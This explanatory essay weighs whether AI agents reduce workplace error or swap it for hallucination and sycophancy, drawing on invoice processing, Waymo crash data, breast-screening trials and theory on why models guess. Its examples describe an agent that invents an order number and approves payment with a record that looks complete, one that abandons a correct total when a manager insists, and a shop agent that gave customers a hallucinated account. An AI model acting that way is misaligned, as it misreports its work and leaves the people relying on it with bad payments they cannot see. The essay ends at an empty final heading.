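# Does replacing human work with AI reduce error, or exchange human error for hallucination and sycophancy?

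## What counts as an error when software takes over a job?

Employers now give AI systems work that people used to do, such as answering customers, writing code and keeping accounts. One argument for this is that people get tired, misread figures and forget steps. AI systems also make errors, often of different kinds. They can state falsehoods fluently (hallucination) and go along with a person who is wrong (sycophancy). *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that unreliability was the most common worry about AI in a survey of more than 80,000 people around the world by the AI company Anthropic. Whether handing a job to AI leaves an organisation with fewer errors or only different ones depends on the task.

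Before a company pays a supplier's invoice, someone in the accounts office compares it with the purchase order, and often with the record of what arrived, and checks that it has not already been paid. A clerk's typical error here is small. For example, one clerk enters invoice number 004817 with the zeros, and a week later another clerk enters a second copy without them. The accounting program treats the entries as different invoices, and the company pays twice. O'Reilly's *Adopt a Standard Invoice Numbering Convention*, a page from an accounting handbook, describes such variations as a major cause of duplicate payments. The University of Kent's *Avoiding Invoice Duplication* reports an audit that found only a few duplicates, all caused by the way staff had entered invoice numbers.

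Now suppose that an AI agent does the checking. This is realistic, since *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists an agent for matching invoices to orders in a catalogue of more than 140 business agents. The agent won't mistype a zero because it is tired. Its typical error is to fill in missing information instead of stopping. For example, when the order number on a scanned invoice is illegible, the agent enters a number that has the right format but belongs to no order. It then approves the payment, leaving a record that looks complete.

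### The clerk's errors

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, defines a human error as an action or decision that the person did not intend, and classes deliberate rule-breaking separately. This definition works badly for comparing people with software, because nobody can say with confidence what a program intended. A wider definition avoids this problem by counting as human error any action or omission by a person that departs from what was intended or required. It includes deliberate shortcuts as well as typing errors.

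The usual classification comes from the psychologist James Reason. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, an article on safety in hospitals, lists these forms among the unsafe acts of people at work. In the accounts office they look like this:

- **Slip.** The plan is right and the action goes wrong. The clerk means to type 1,450 and types 1,540.
- **Lapse.** The clerk forgets a step. The phone rings, and afterwards she never checks whether the goods arrived.
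- **Mistake.** The action goes to plan and the plan is wrong. The clerk applies last year's price list, believing that it is still in force, and passes an overcharge.
- **Violation.** The clerk knowingly breaks a rule. On the last day of the month he approves forty invoices without opening the orders, because suppliers are waiting for their money.

The remedies differ by type of error. According to HSE, training is the key to avoiding mistakes, but it cannot eliminate slips and lapses, which happen in familiar work that people do without concentrating. Better design can make slips and lapses rarer. Violations usually come from a wish to get the job done, and seldom from malice. The appeal of automation is most obvious for slips and lapses. But if somebody loads the clerk's outdated price list into the agent, the agent will repeat the clerk's mistake.

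### The design behind the slip

Calling the double payment "human error" and reminding staff to type carefully would overlook the company's part in it. The company never said whether to type the zeros, and it bought a program that cannot recognise 4817 and 004817 as the same invoice. SAO's *Paying vendors twice is a problem* (2022), a note from the state auditor in Washington, explains that most accounting software looks for a repeated invoice number only within a single supplier record. If the supplier appears twice in the company's files, the check can fail however carefully the clerk types. At Kent, some individuals submitted invoices with no number, or with the same number every time, and staff had to work out what to enter.

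Reason calls such faults latent conditions. Designers, managers and writers of procedures build them into the work, and they can lie dormant for years until someone's slip sets them off. He cites aircraft maintenance, where about 90% of quality lapses were judged blameless. OSHwiki, the EU workplace safety agency's encyclopedia, describes human error as a label that people attach after the fact. HSE tells investigators to find out why a person failed instead of stopping at "operator error".

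A company may be able to get some of the gain it hopes for from AI without using AI, by adding a rule about zeros and cleaning up its supplier file. Replacing the clerk doesn't remove the latent conditions, so an agent that searches a file with duplicate records can make the same mistake.

Blame also distorts the count of human errors. OSHwiki describes a Japanese railway that sent drivers who made errors to a mandatory class. The drivers stopped reporting their errors to avoid losing face. A low number of recorded errors may mean only that people have reason to hide them.

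### What a language model and an agent are

A conventional accounting program follows rules that a programmer wrote, whereas a language model learns regularities from data. Developers train it on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations, then train it further to follow instructions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these stages pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, the model processes an immense number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, to reduce its errors. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and with feedback that rewards some outputs and penalises others. During training, no one has to write down the rule that an invoice must match its order. The instruction to compare the documents comes later, in ordinary language.

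An agent is a language model that takes many steps towards a goal, using tools such as files, code and web services. In the invoice task, the model receives its instructions and the scanned page, then requests an order lookup. The surrounding software runs the request and returns the result, and the model makes further requests in the same way until it approves or holds the invoice. A wrong number at an early step can carry through to every later step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that agents had become increasingly capable and reliable but remained prone to basic errors.

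### An invented number and a wrong total

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The researchers attribute such guesses to the statistics of training and to tests that reward guessing. The alternative is abstention, which means declining to answer or act when the system is not sure enough. For example, if an invoice has an illegible order number, the system would hold the payment and ask.

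Whether an answer counts as an error depends on what it is checked against. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and then answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The answer contradicts the passage but is true of the world. Bookkeeping needs both standards, because an agent might report an invoice total of 1,450 as 1,540, which contradicts the document it was given, or invent an order number, which contradicts the company's records.

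Not every AI error is a hallucination, as Kalai and colleagues point out. *FinMaster* (2025) tested models, since replaced by newer ones, on accounting work. It found that DeepSeek-V3 added interest payable that did not exist, while GPT-4.1 ignored depreciation in a cash flow calculation. The invented interest is a hallucination, but the missing depreciation looks much like a clerk's oversight.

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to go along with what a user believes or wants when the evidence points the other way. Suppose the lines of an invoice add up to 9,400 but the printed total is 9,800. The agent adds the lines correctly and holds the payment. The manager writes that she has checked the total herself, that it is right, and that the supplier needs paying today. The agent replies that she is correct and approves 9,800, even though it already had the right sum. Running the task again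 without the manager's message can help tell the two failures apart. The wrong approval should disappear, but the invented order number may well come back, since the manager's message didn't prompt it.

*Project Vend* (2025) describes a real shop where an AI agent showed both hallucination and something close to sycophancy. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had the agent, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model now several generations old, run a small store in Anthropic's office for about a month. For a time the agent told customers to send payments to a hallucinated account. Customers also talked it into numerous discounts, and it gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube. When an employee asked why it offered a staff discount if 99% of its customers were staff, the agent praised the point and later announced an end to discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic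 speculated that training the model as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. The discounts are only loosely an example of sycophancy, because customers were mostly asking for favours rather than insisting on something false, but the agent gave in to them in a similar way.

The two failures can also combine, as when an agent defends the manager's 9,800 by citing a surcharge agreement that does not exist. People fail in similar ways. Kalai and colleagues compare hallucination to students bluffing in an exam, and a clerk who knowingly passes a wrong total because the boss insists has committed a violation in Reason's sense. So we cannot tell from these failures alone whether the clerk or the agent does the job better.

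### Who still does the task

Substitution means that an AI system does a task that a person used to do. Assistance means that a person still does the task and is responsible for it, with help from an AI system. The same product can do either. For example, the catalogue that lists the matching agent also lists an agent for invoice exceptions, which either handles them itself or offers the user different ways to resolve them.

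Much of the published evidence on AI at work comes from settings where AI assists a person. These results do not carry over directly to AI that replaces the person, because they include the effect of the person catching errors that would otherwise go through. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of coding assistants, which spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a programmer reviews the output before it takes effect. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone. *Better Bill GPT* (2025) comes closer to testing replacement, since it compares language models directly with early-career and experienced reviewers of legal invoices.

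In practice, it can be hard to tell whether software is assisting a worker or replacing her. If a clerk must sign off on five hundred of an agent's decisions a day and has ten seconds for each, the company has more or less replaced her with the agent, even if the agent officially only assists her.

### Four quantities, and what an accuracy figure leaves out

Whether the clerk's errors or the agent's do more harm depends on how often they occur, how severe they are, how likely someone is to notice them, and whether they are correlated.

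Frequency is the simplest measure of error, calculated as the number of errors divided by the number of chances to make one. Comparing frequencies requires a common unit, since a checker who gets one field wrong on each of ten invoices has a low error rate per field but a 100% error rate per invoice.

Severity is the harm an error does if nobody corrects it. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by having a language model give each rule breach a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Their safety score is 1 minus the probability of a breach times the average weight of the breaches. An agent with mild breaches (weight 0.25) in 8% of tasks scores 0.98, and so does an agent with grave breaches (weight 1) in 2%, so even a severity-weighted average can hide how serious the errors are. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide a rare catastrophe. They tested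 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In a simulated customer service job, wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach, though severe breaches were rare among the newest models.

How likely someone is to notice an error depends partly on the traces it leaves. When the clerk types 1,540 against an order for 1,450, the next person can see the mismatch. The invented order number is a silent error, meaning that the work still looks complete and correct, and only someone who looks the number up will find it. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or their own judgement, makes that check less likely. If an agent stated lower confidence on the cases it gets wrong, a reviewer could start with those. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models had generally improved at this in the customer service job, but not noticeably on GAIA,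 a set of general research and file-handling tasks.

Errors are correlated when several workers or systems make them on the same items, so that one does not catch the other's. Suppose two checkers each miss 5% of faulty invoices. If their misses are independent, both will miss only one in 400 faulty invoices. If they miss the same ones, one in 20 will get past both, and the second checker will catch nothing the first missed. Reason compares defences to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, and an accident gets through when the holes line up. People's errors are not independent either because, as he notes, the same circumstances can provoke similar errors in different people. The worry is greater with AI because many agents may run on one model. After its shop experiment, Anthropic warned that agents built on similar models might go wrong for similar reasons.

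However, copies of a model do not always fail together. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and scored consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five runs give a score of 0.36. Consistency was low across all the models, so a second run of the same agent may catch some errors and repeat others.

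Average accuracy measures only how often errors occur. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests AI-built invoice checkers on 60 invoices, scores the share of correct decisions separately from the share of faulty invoices caught, and describes a missed fault as the costly error. Suppose six of the 60 invoices are faulty. A program that approves everything is right 54 times, an accuracy of 90%, but catches no faults. A clerk who stops all six faulty invoices and six sound ones is also right 54 times. Her six errors will come to light when the suppliers call to complain about the delay. The program's errors are six bad payments, which may go unnoticed because an overpaid supplier may have no reason to call.

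## How often do people err, and where has automation reduced it?

Automation ought to remove errors like a clerk typing 1,540 for 1,450. How much an employer would gain depends on how often clerks make such errors, and few offices keep count. Human error is better measured where someone outside the job records it, as the police do after a crash or a hospital does after a missed cancer. Driving and breast screening are also two well-measured cases where a machine took over all or part of the human work and errors fell.

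### Human error rates in driving, screening and puzzles

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), measured how often people crash in the urban areas of San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Austin. It used police records of crashes from 2021 to 2024, excluding those on freeways, and official estimates of the miles driven. Human drivers had 4.06 crashes per million miles, or about one every 246,000 miles. This is only a rough measure of error because it includes drivers hit by someone else and misses unreported crashes, which make up around half of the total according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

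In breast screening, radiologists look for cancer in X-rays of women who have no symptoms. A cancer that causes symptoms after a woman gets the all-clear but before her next appointment is called an interval cancer, and it may be one the radiologists missed. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* puts interval cancers at around 30% of all cancers in screened women. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German data from 2011 to 2016, when screening found only about 70% of cancers even with two radiologists reading the X-rays.

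Some interval cancers are not reader errors, because the tumour grew quickly after the X-ray or did not show up on it. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) reviewed the earlier X-rays of 429 women in southern Sweden who had developed interval cancers. Two experienced radiologists sorted the X-rays into true negatives, those with minimal signs, and false negatives. A weakness of such reviews is that it is easier to call a faint shadow a tumour once you know that a tumour followed.

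The 30% is the share of cancers that screening misses, and the missed cancers are a much smaller share of all women screened. If screening finds five cancers per 1,000 women, and those are 70% of the total, it misses about two per 1,000, or 0.2%. A manager who saw only the 0.2% error rate might conclude that there was nothing worth improving.

Error rates are far higher on unfamiliar problems. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset of more than 1,700 people solving ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a hidden rule about coloured grids from a few examples. On one set of 400 puzzles, people were right on an estimated 59.9% of single attempts, an error rate of about 40%. Human error rates apply only to particular tasks, so there is no general rate to compare with an AI system's.

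### Estimating a rate that nobody has counted

When no one has counted the errors people make in a task, engineers can estimate the error rate with human reliability analysis. This method, familiar from nuclear power, treats a person rather like a component that fails with some probability. In one version, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, an analyst splits a task into steps and gives each step an error probability. Suppose a clerk copies ten fields from an invoice and gets each field wrong once in 1,000 times. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in the ten fields is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%.

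The analyst then adjusts for working conditions. Say that time pressure multiplies the chance of an error by 10, fatigue by 5 and a badly designed screen by 10. (These numbers are only for illustration.) Together they multiply it by 500, which turns one in 1,000 into one in two. Plain multiplication breaks down here, because one more bad condition could push the probability above 1. SPAR-H, a method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, has a correction for this that in effect multiplies the odds instead. If *p* is the starting probability and *k* the combined multiplier, the adjusted probability is:

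*kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

This gives the tired, hurried clerk with the bad screen an error rate of about one in three fields. Removing the fatigue alone would cut that to about 9%, and fixing the screen alone would cut it to about 5%.

Software does not get tired, so automating the task removes the fatigue multiplier. But in this made-up office, a better screen would prevent more errors without replacing the clerk. Real estimates are rough because the multipliers rest partly on expert judgement, so they are more useful for deciding which condition to fix first than for predicting how many errors an office will make.

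### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo runs a taxi service in five American urban areas with nobody in the driver's seat. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles this way, according to Waymo. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Their rate of crashes that caused serious injury or death was 95% lower.

Waymo builds its human benchmark from police records and mileage in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on surface streets, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, since a collision between two human drivers involves two of them. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report. This correction favours Waymo, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 per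 million miles, and the reduction would still be about 74%.

Waymo also breaks the injury crashes down by type, and compares them with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
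| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The gain is smallest for front-to-rear crashes, probably because a car can do little about the driver behind it.

These are a company's figures about its own product, so the IIHS study is a useful check. It covers an earlier period, up to the end of 2024, and about 50 million driverless miles. The federal regulator made Waymo report even very minor contact, while human drivers often do not report real crashes, so Teoh and colleagues read the description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. By that test Waymo had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human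 rate, based on only two crashes. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into them 40% less often, a difference that could be due to chance.

Other companies do not publish enough mileage for anyone to calculate their crash rates, so *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types. The share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. The share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large. Tired or hurried drivers are known to run off the road and misjudge gaps in traffic, so this is roughly the pattern one would expect if automation were removing those errors.

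Several limits affect how far this comparison generalises. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and a sober, alert driver would be harder to beat. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, alert drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty when they crashed, which left fewer people to injure. Empty cars cannot explain the whole gain, because crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82% in Waymo's data, and airbags fire in empty cars too. The IIHS sample included no deaths, but at the human rate only about one would be expected in 50 million miles. People also still play a part in the driving, because Waymo's cars can contact a remote worker for information in confusing situations.

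### The accidents that people prevent

Removing people would not necessarily prevent most accidents, even though human error causes most of them, as people who favour automation often point out. Imagine a factory with 1,000 equipment faults a year. The operators catch 990, and the other ten lead to accidents. Investigators correctly attribute nine of the ten to an operator who missed an alarm, so human error causes 90% of accidents. The factory then replaces the operators with a machine that never misses an alarm but handles unusual faults badly, and it catches only 980 faults. Accidents double to 20, even though operator error no longer causes any of them.

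The 90% figure left out the 990 faults that people had dealt with. People rarely record such successes, as when a clerk prevents a double payment by calling a supplier about an odd invoice number.

Some evidence for driverless cars has the same gap. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own system in place of a human driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the sample included only crashes that people had failed to prevent, so the simulations don't show how the system would have handled the near misses that human drivers got out of. Crash rates per mile are better evidence because the miles include those near misses.

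### The MASAI breast screening trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is a randomised trial in Sweden's public screening programme. In one group, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays, the standard procedure. In the other, software first scored the X-rays for risk. Those with low or intermediate risk went to one radiologist and those with high risk went to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The software therefore replaced the second reader for many women, and it also advised the radiologists as they read.

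In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists using the software found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 with standard reading, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. A later analysis, reported by an expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with the software against 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%, with 44% less reading for the radiologists.

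Screening can find tumours that would never have done any harm, so finding more cancers does not necessarily mean making fewer errors. The panel thinks this is unlikely to explain the extra cancers, since most were invasive but still small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. A more direct test is the number of interval cancers, which cause symptoms between screening appointments and should become less common if the software helps radiologists find tumours they would otherwise miss. In the follow-up, interval cancers were 12% lower with the software, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers designed this comparison to show that the new method was no worse, which it did. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was significantly higher with the software, by 6.7%.

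The trial gives good evidence that one radiologist using this software can replace two radiologists for many women. It did not test the software alone, and its cancer counts cannot show whether radiologists who rely on the software gradually lose skill.

### What carries over to office work

The MASAI software is a convolutional neural network, a type of program that learns to recognise patterns in images. The version that Lång and colleagues studied gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Waymo's system uses sensor readings to control a car. Neither works as a language model does, by reading and writing ordinary language. Both can be wrong, but a risk score cannot contain an invented surcharge agreement, and a radiologist cannot get the software to lower a score by insisting that she has checked. An agent that handles invoices reads and writes ordinary language, so it is open to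 both hallucination and sycophancy.

An employer therefore cannot apply the 82% or the 29% to an accounts office. The results are still relevant, because they show that a machine can outperform people at a repetitive task that demands constant attention. Employers can also learn from the organisations, which kept people available for difficult cases and measured results against something outside the system, such as injuries or later cancers. To get similar evidence about its invoice agent, a company would have to count wrong payments before and after the change, including those that only an audit would find.

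Jang's study also includes a piece of office work. The crash reports contain free text written by the companies that run the cars, and Jang had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read it and fill in a form. Compared with the coded fields in the reports, the model's answers were right 99.6% of the time about whether the crash happened on a public road, but only 74.4% of the time about the type of crash. The coded fields showed that the driverless car had hit the other party in 26 crashes, and the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang attributes this to the model drifting towards the companies' own accounts, although its instructions were to go by the points of contact alone. A tired person filling in the same form would probably make scattered errors, whereas the model's errors tended to clear the driverless car.

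### Slips that language models seldom make

Newspaper corrections give a good picture of the errors that people make in written work. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, sorted 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei printed between 2020 and 2023. Wrong names were the largest group, with 57 cases. Another 49 were errors of three kinds that looked distinctively human:

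- **Character conversion (23 cases).** A Japanese writer types the sound of a word and then chooses among characters that share that sound. Picking the wrong one can turn a manager called Honda into a different Honda.
- **Digits (15 cases).** The writer puts two tons instead of 20,000 tons.
- **Units and periods (11 cases).** The writer gives a price per barrel that should be per gallon.

The researchers then looked for the same errors in 620 hallucinations from two collections of wrong answers by language models, and found one case. When the models got a number wrong, they mostly gave another with the same number of digits. When they got a name wrong, they often gave another of the same type, such as one former prime minister instead of another.

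This supports the claim that automation removes slips, at least slips of the hand, but it also suggests that the errors that disappear are among the easier ones to notice. A reader who knows nothing about a shipment may still question a cargo of two tons, but 23,000 tons in place of 28,000 looks normal. When the researchers planted errors in articles and asked GPT-5.4 to find them without looking anything up, it found only 38.8% of the wrong words overall, though it did relatively well on digits and units. It did much worse on real corrections, so a model that seldom makes a given slip may still miss it in someone else's work.

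The count of one in 620 is weaker evidence than it looks. HaluEval, which supplied 375 of the hallucinations, dates from 2023, and its false answers were deliberately induced. Both collections consist of answers to questions, and a short answer offers fewer chances to confuse barrels with gallons than a news article does. The corrections include only errors that somebody noticed and the paper chose to print, all of them in Japanese. The study compares types of error, not their frequency, so it does not show whether a model writing Nikkei's articles would need fewer corrections.

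### Can errors of reasoning be told apart?

Automation can reduce slips more easily than mistakes in the plan itself, where people and models look more alike. LeGris and colleagues studied wrong answers to the ARC puzzles by people and by two openly available models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. For each wrong answer, they began with a short program that solves the puzzle correctly. A language model suggested small changes to it, and the researchers ran each changed program and kept those that produced exactly that wrong answer. These programs are guesses at the rule the person or model followed.

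In one puzzle, the solver should colour the odd shape red and the others blue. The most common wrong answer fits the rule "colour the rightmost shape red". That rule works for the first two examples but fails on the third, so people seem to have settled on it too early.

The method reproduced about half of people's wrong answers and 51% to 63% of the models'. For both people and models, the programs that reproduced the errors tended to be simpler than the correct one, and many fitted only some of the examples. The most common error in both groups was relying on the wrong feature of the puzzle, such as a shape's position instead of its form. It accounted for 45% of the reproduced human errors and 43% to 64% of the reproduced model errors.

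The researchers then trained classifiers to tell whether a person or a model had made a given error. Given one human error and one model error from the same puzzle, the classifiers picked out the model's about two-thirds of the time, compared with half by guessing. They did best with errors from the weaker set-ups, in which GPT-OSS-120B had less room to reason. The classifiers did not reliably beat chance on errors from the two set-ups that were more accurate than people.

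People still differed slightly from the models. They more often skipped a single drawing or colouring step, in about 12% of errors against 2% to 9% for the models, while the models more often used irrelevant arithmetic. The researchers had removed human answers that looked like slips in carrying out a rule, so the resemblance they found does not cover such slips. The classifiers also used fairly coarse features, and the most capable models now solve nearly all of these puzzles, so the study provides little evidence about the errors those models still make.

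People and models tended to err on different puzzles, even where their errors looked alike. The difficulty of a puzzle for people correlated only weakly with its difficulty for models (0.30 to 0.34), while the correlations between model set-ups were 0.49 to 0.82. If the same holds for invoices, a clerk who actually checks an agent's work is more likely to catch its mistakes than a second agent is.

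## Why do language models state falsehoods, and how does this show in their work?

An agent built on a language model may fill in an order number it cannot read, whereas a clerk would know that she couldn't read it. Kalai and colleagues, who got three wrong birthdays from DeepSeek-V3, attribute false statements to both stages of training. They argue that pre-training would produce them even if every sentence in the training text were true. Post-training could remove many of them, but the usual way of scoring models rewards guessing.

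### Is this output valid?

The argument starts from the idea that a model which imitated true text perfectly could also be used to recognise true statements, by accepting those to which the model gives a high enough probability. So if nothing in the training text helps to tell true statements of some kind from false ones, a model cannot write that kind of statement reliably either. For example, models rarely misspell words because spelling has patterns they can learn, but a person's name gives no clue to their date of birth, so a model that has never read the date can only guess.

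Kalai and colleagues turn this into a test that they call Is-It-Valid. Half of the items are true statements drawn from the training text, and half are false statements picked at random from all the plausible ones. The model's own probabilities decide which items to accept. The share of mistakes in this test sets a minimum for the share of false statements that the model writes:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

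The symbols have these meanings:

- *err* is the share of the model's output that is false.
- *err_iiv* is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the model's probabilities sort wrongly. The rule is to accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
- *V* is the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each.
- *δ* measures miscalibration. Take all the statements that the rule accepts, and add up the probability that the model gives them. Then add up their probability in the training text. δ is the difference between the two sums.

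The rule errs when it accepts a false statement or rejects a true one. Suppose it accepts a tenth of all false statements. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than a tenth of its output. Now suppose the true statements it rejects make up a tenth of the training text. If δ is zero, rejected statements also make up a tenth of the model's output. True statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be false. Adding the two cases gives the bound. The 2 appears in the bound because true and false statements each make up half of the test.

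In one example, a model has learned what a birthday sentence looks like but has no information about a certain group of people, so it spreads its guesses evenly over 365 days. No date stands out, so the rule rejects everything and sorts half the items wrongly. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the bound is 2 × ½ − 1/364 − 0, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

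The bound would be weak if δ were large, but ordinary pre-training tends to make δ small. If the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities up or down together would bring it closer to the training text, and the training algorithm searches for such improvements. Kalai and colleagues compare a model with small δ to a weather forecaster whose average forecast chance of rain matches how often it rains.

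### Birthdays that appear once

Einstein's birthday appears many times in most models' training text, and they seldom get it wrong. Other birthdays appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. According to Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has just finished pre-training should get at least about 20% of all the birthdays wrong.

The reasoning goes back to a method Alan Turing used to estimate how much a sample has missed. If 20% of the birthday notices in a sample concern people who appear only once, the chance that the next notice concerns somebody new is also about 20%. A model that imitates the notices will give birthdays for people who weren't in them at about that rate, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong. It will answer "I don't know" only as often as that answer appears in its training text.

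The exact result subtracts a few corrections from the 20%. With *sr* for the share of training examples that are one-off facts and *N* for the number of examples, the error rate for birthdays is, with at least 99% probability, no lower than:

sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With 100 million examples and δ at zero, this comes to 18%. With only a million examples, the guaranteed minimum is 8%, so the rule of thumb needs a lot of data. The researchers also prove that some well-calibrated method gets the error rate down to about *sr*, so the guaranteed minimum can't be raised much.

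Language models also state falsehoods for reasons other than missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered "two" or "three" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, although the answer is in the question. Models read text in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", so they do not see single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and got it right. Other causes of false statements are errors in the training text, unusual questions, and problems too hard for any computer to solve in reasonable time.

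### Why tests reward a guess

All of this applies to base models, which have been pre-trained but not yet taught to follow instructions. The products that offices buy have had further training, and the bound sets no minimum error rate for them, whether 20% or any other figure. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is avoidable, contrary to the popular conclusion. They point out that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. It would imitate ordinary text poorly, so its δ would be large, but a customer would not mind that.

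Further training could therefore teach a model to abstain. The researchers think it often doesn't because developers want high scores on well-known tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. One abstains on those 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, makes about 30 false statements and scores about 70, so it ranks higher.

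Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues looked at are scored this way. The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

### When abstaining pays

The proposed remedy is to tell the model what a mistake will cost. Each question comes with a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *c*, answering earns on average:

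c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when *c* is greater than *t*. The table shows the average score for answering, at three levels of confidence:

| Chance of being right | No penalty | t = 0.5 (lose 1) | t = 0.75 (lose 3) | t = 0.9 (lose 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3. Under the usual scoring, answering never lowers a model's score. At a threshold of 75%, a model that is 60% sure of an order number should hold the payment and ask, and one that is 80% sure should enter the number. With a penalty of 3, the model that guessed in the earlier example would fall from 70 points to −20, while the cautious one would keep its 60.

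Researchers had used penalties for wrong answers before, but Kalai and colleagues want to state the penalties in the question and add them to the tests developers already care about, instead of creating more specialist tests for hallucination. They accept that the confidence thresholds would be somewhat arbitrary, because the right penalty depends on the harm a wrong answer does, which nobody can work out for every user. But they argue that a single model can do well at every stated threshold by answering only when its confidence is high enough.

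That depends on the model having a usable sense of its own confidence, for which there is some evidence. A chart from OpenAI shows that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. Kalai and colleagues argue for the remedy but report no experiment in which a model trained under the new scoring hallucinates less. They also leave open whether existing models would adjust their answers to a stated threshold.

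The theory also has limits as an account of truth. *Innovation* (2026), which extends earlier work by Kalai and Vempala, notes that their framework defines a fact as whatever belongs to the source of the training text. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement was true. The 2025 version avoids this by letting the researcher decide which statements count as errors, but it still assumes that the training text contains no errors. It also counts a long biography with one wrong date as a single error, just like one that is false throughout.

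Giving the model a search tool helps with missing facts, but when a search finds nothing, the usual scoring still rewards a guess. Specialist legal research tools look up documents before they answer, yet they hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33% in a 2025 study that UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites.

### Hallucination rates from 0.8% to 86%

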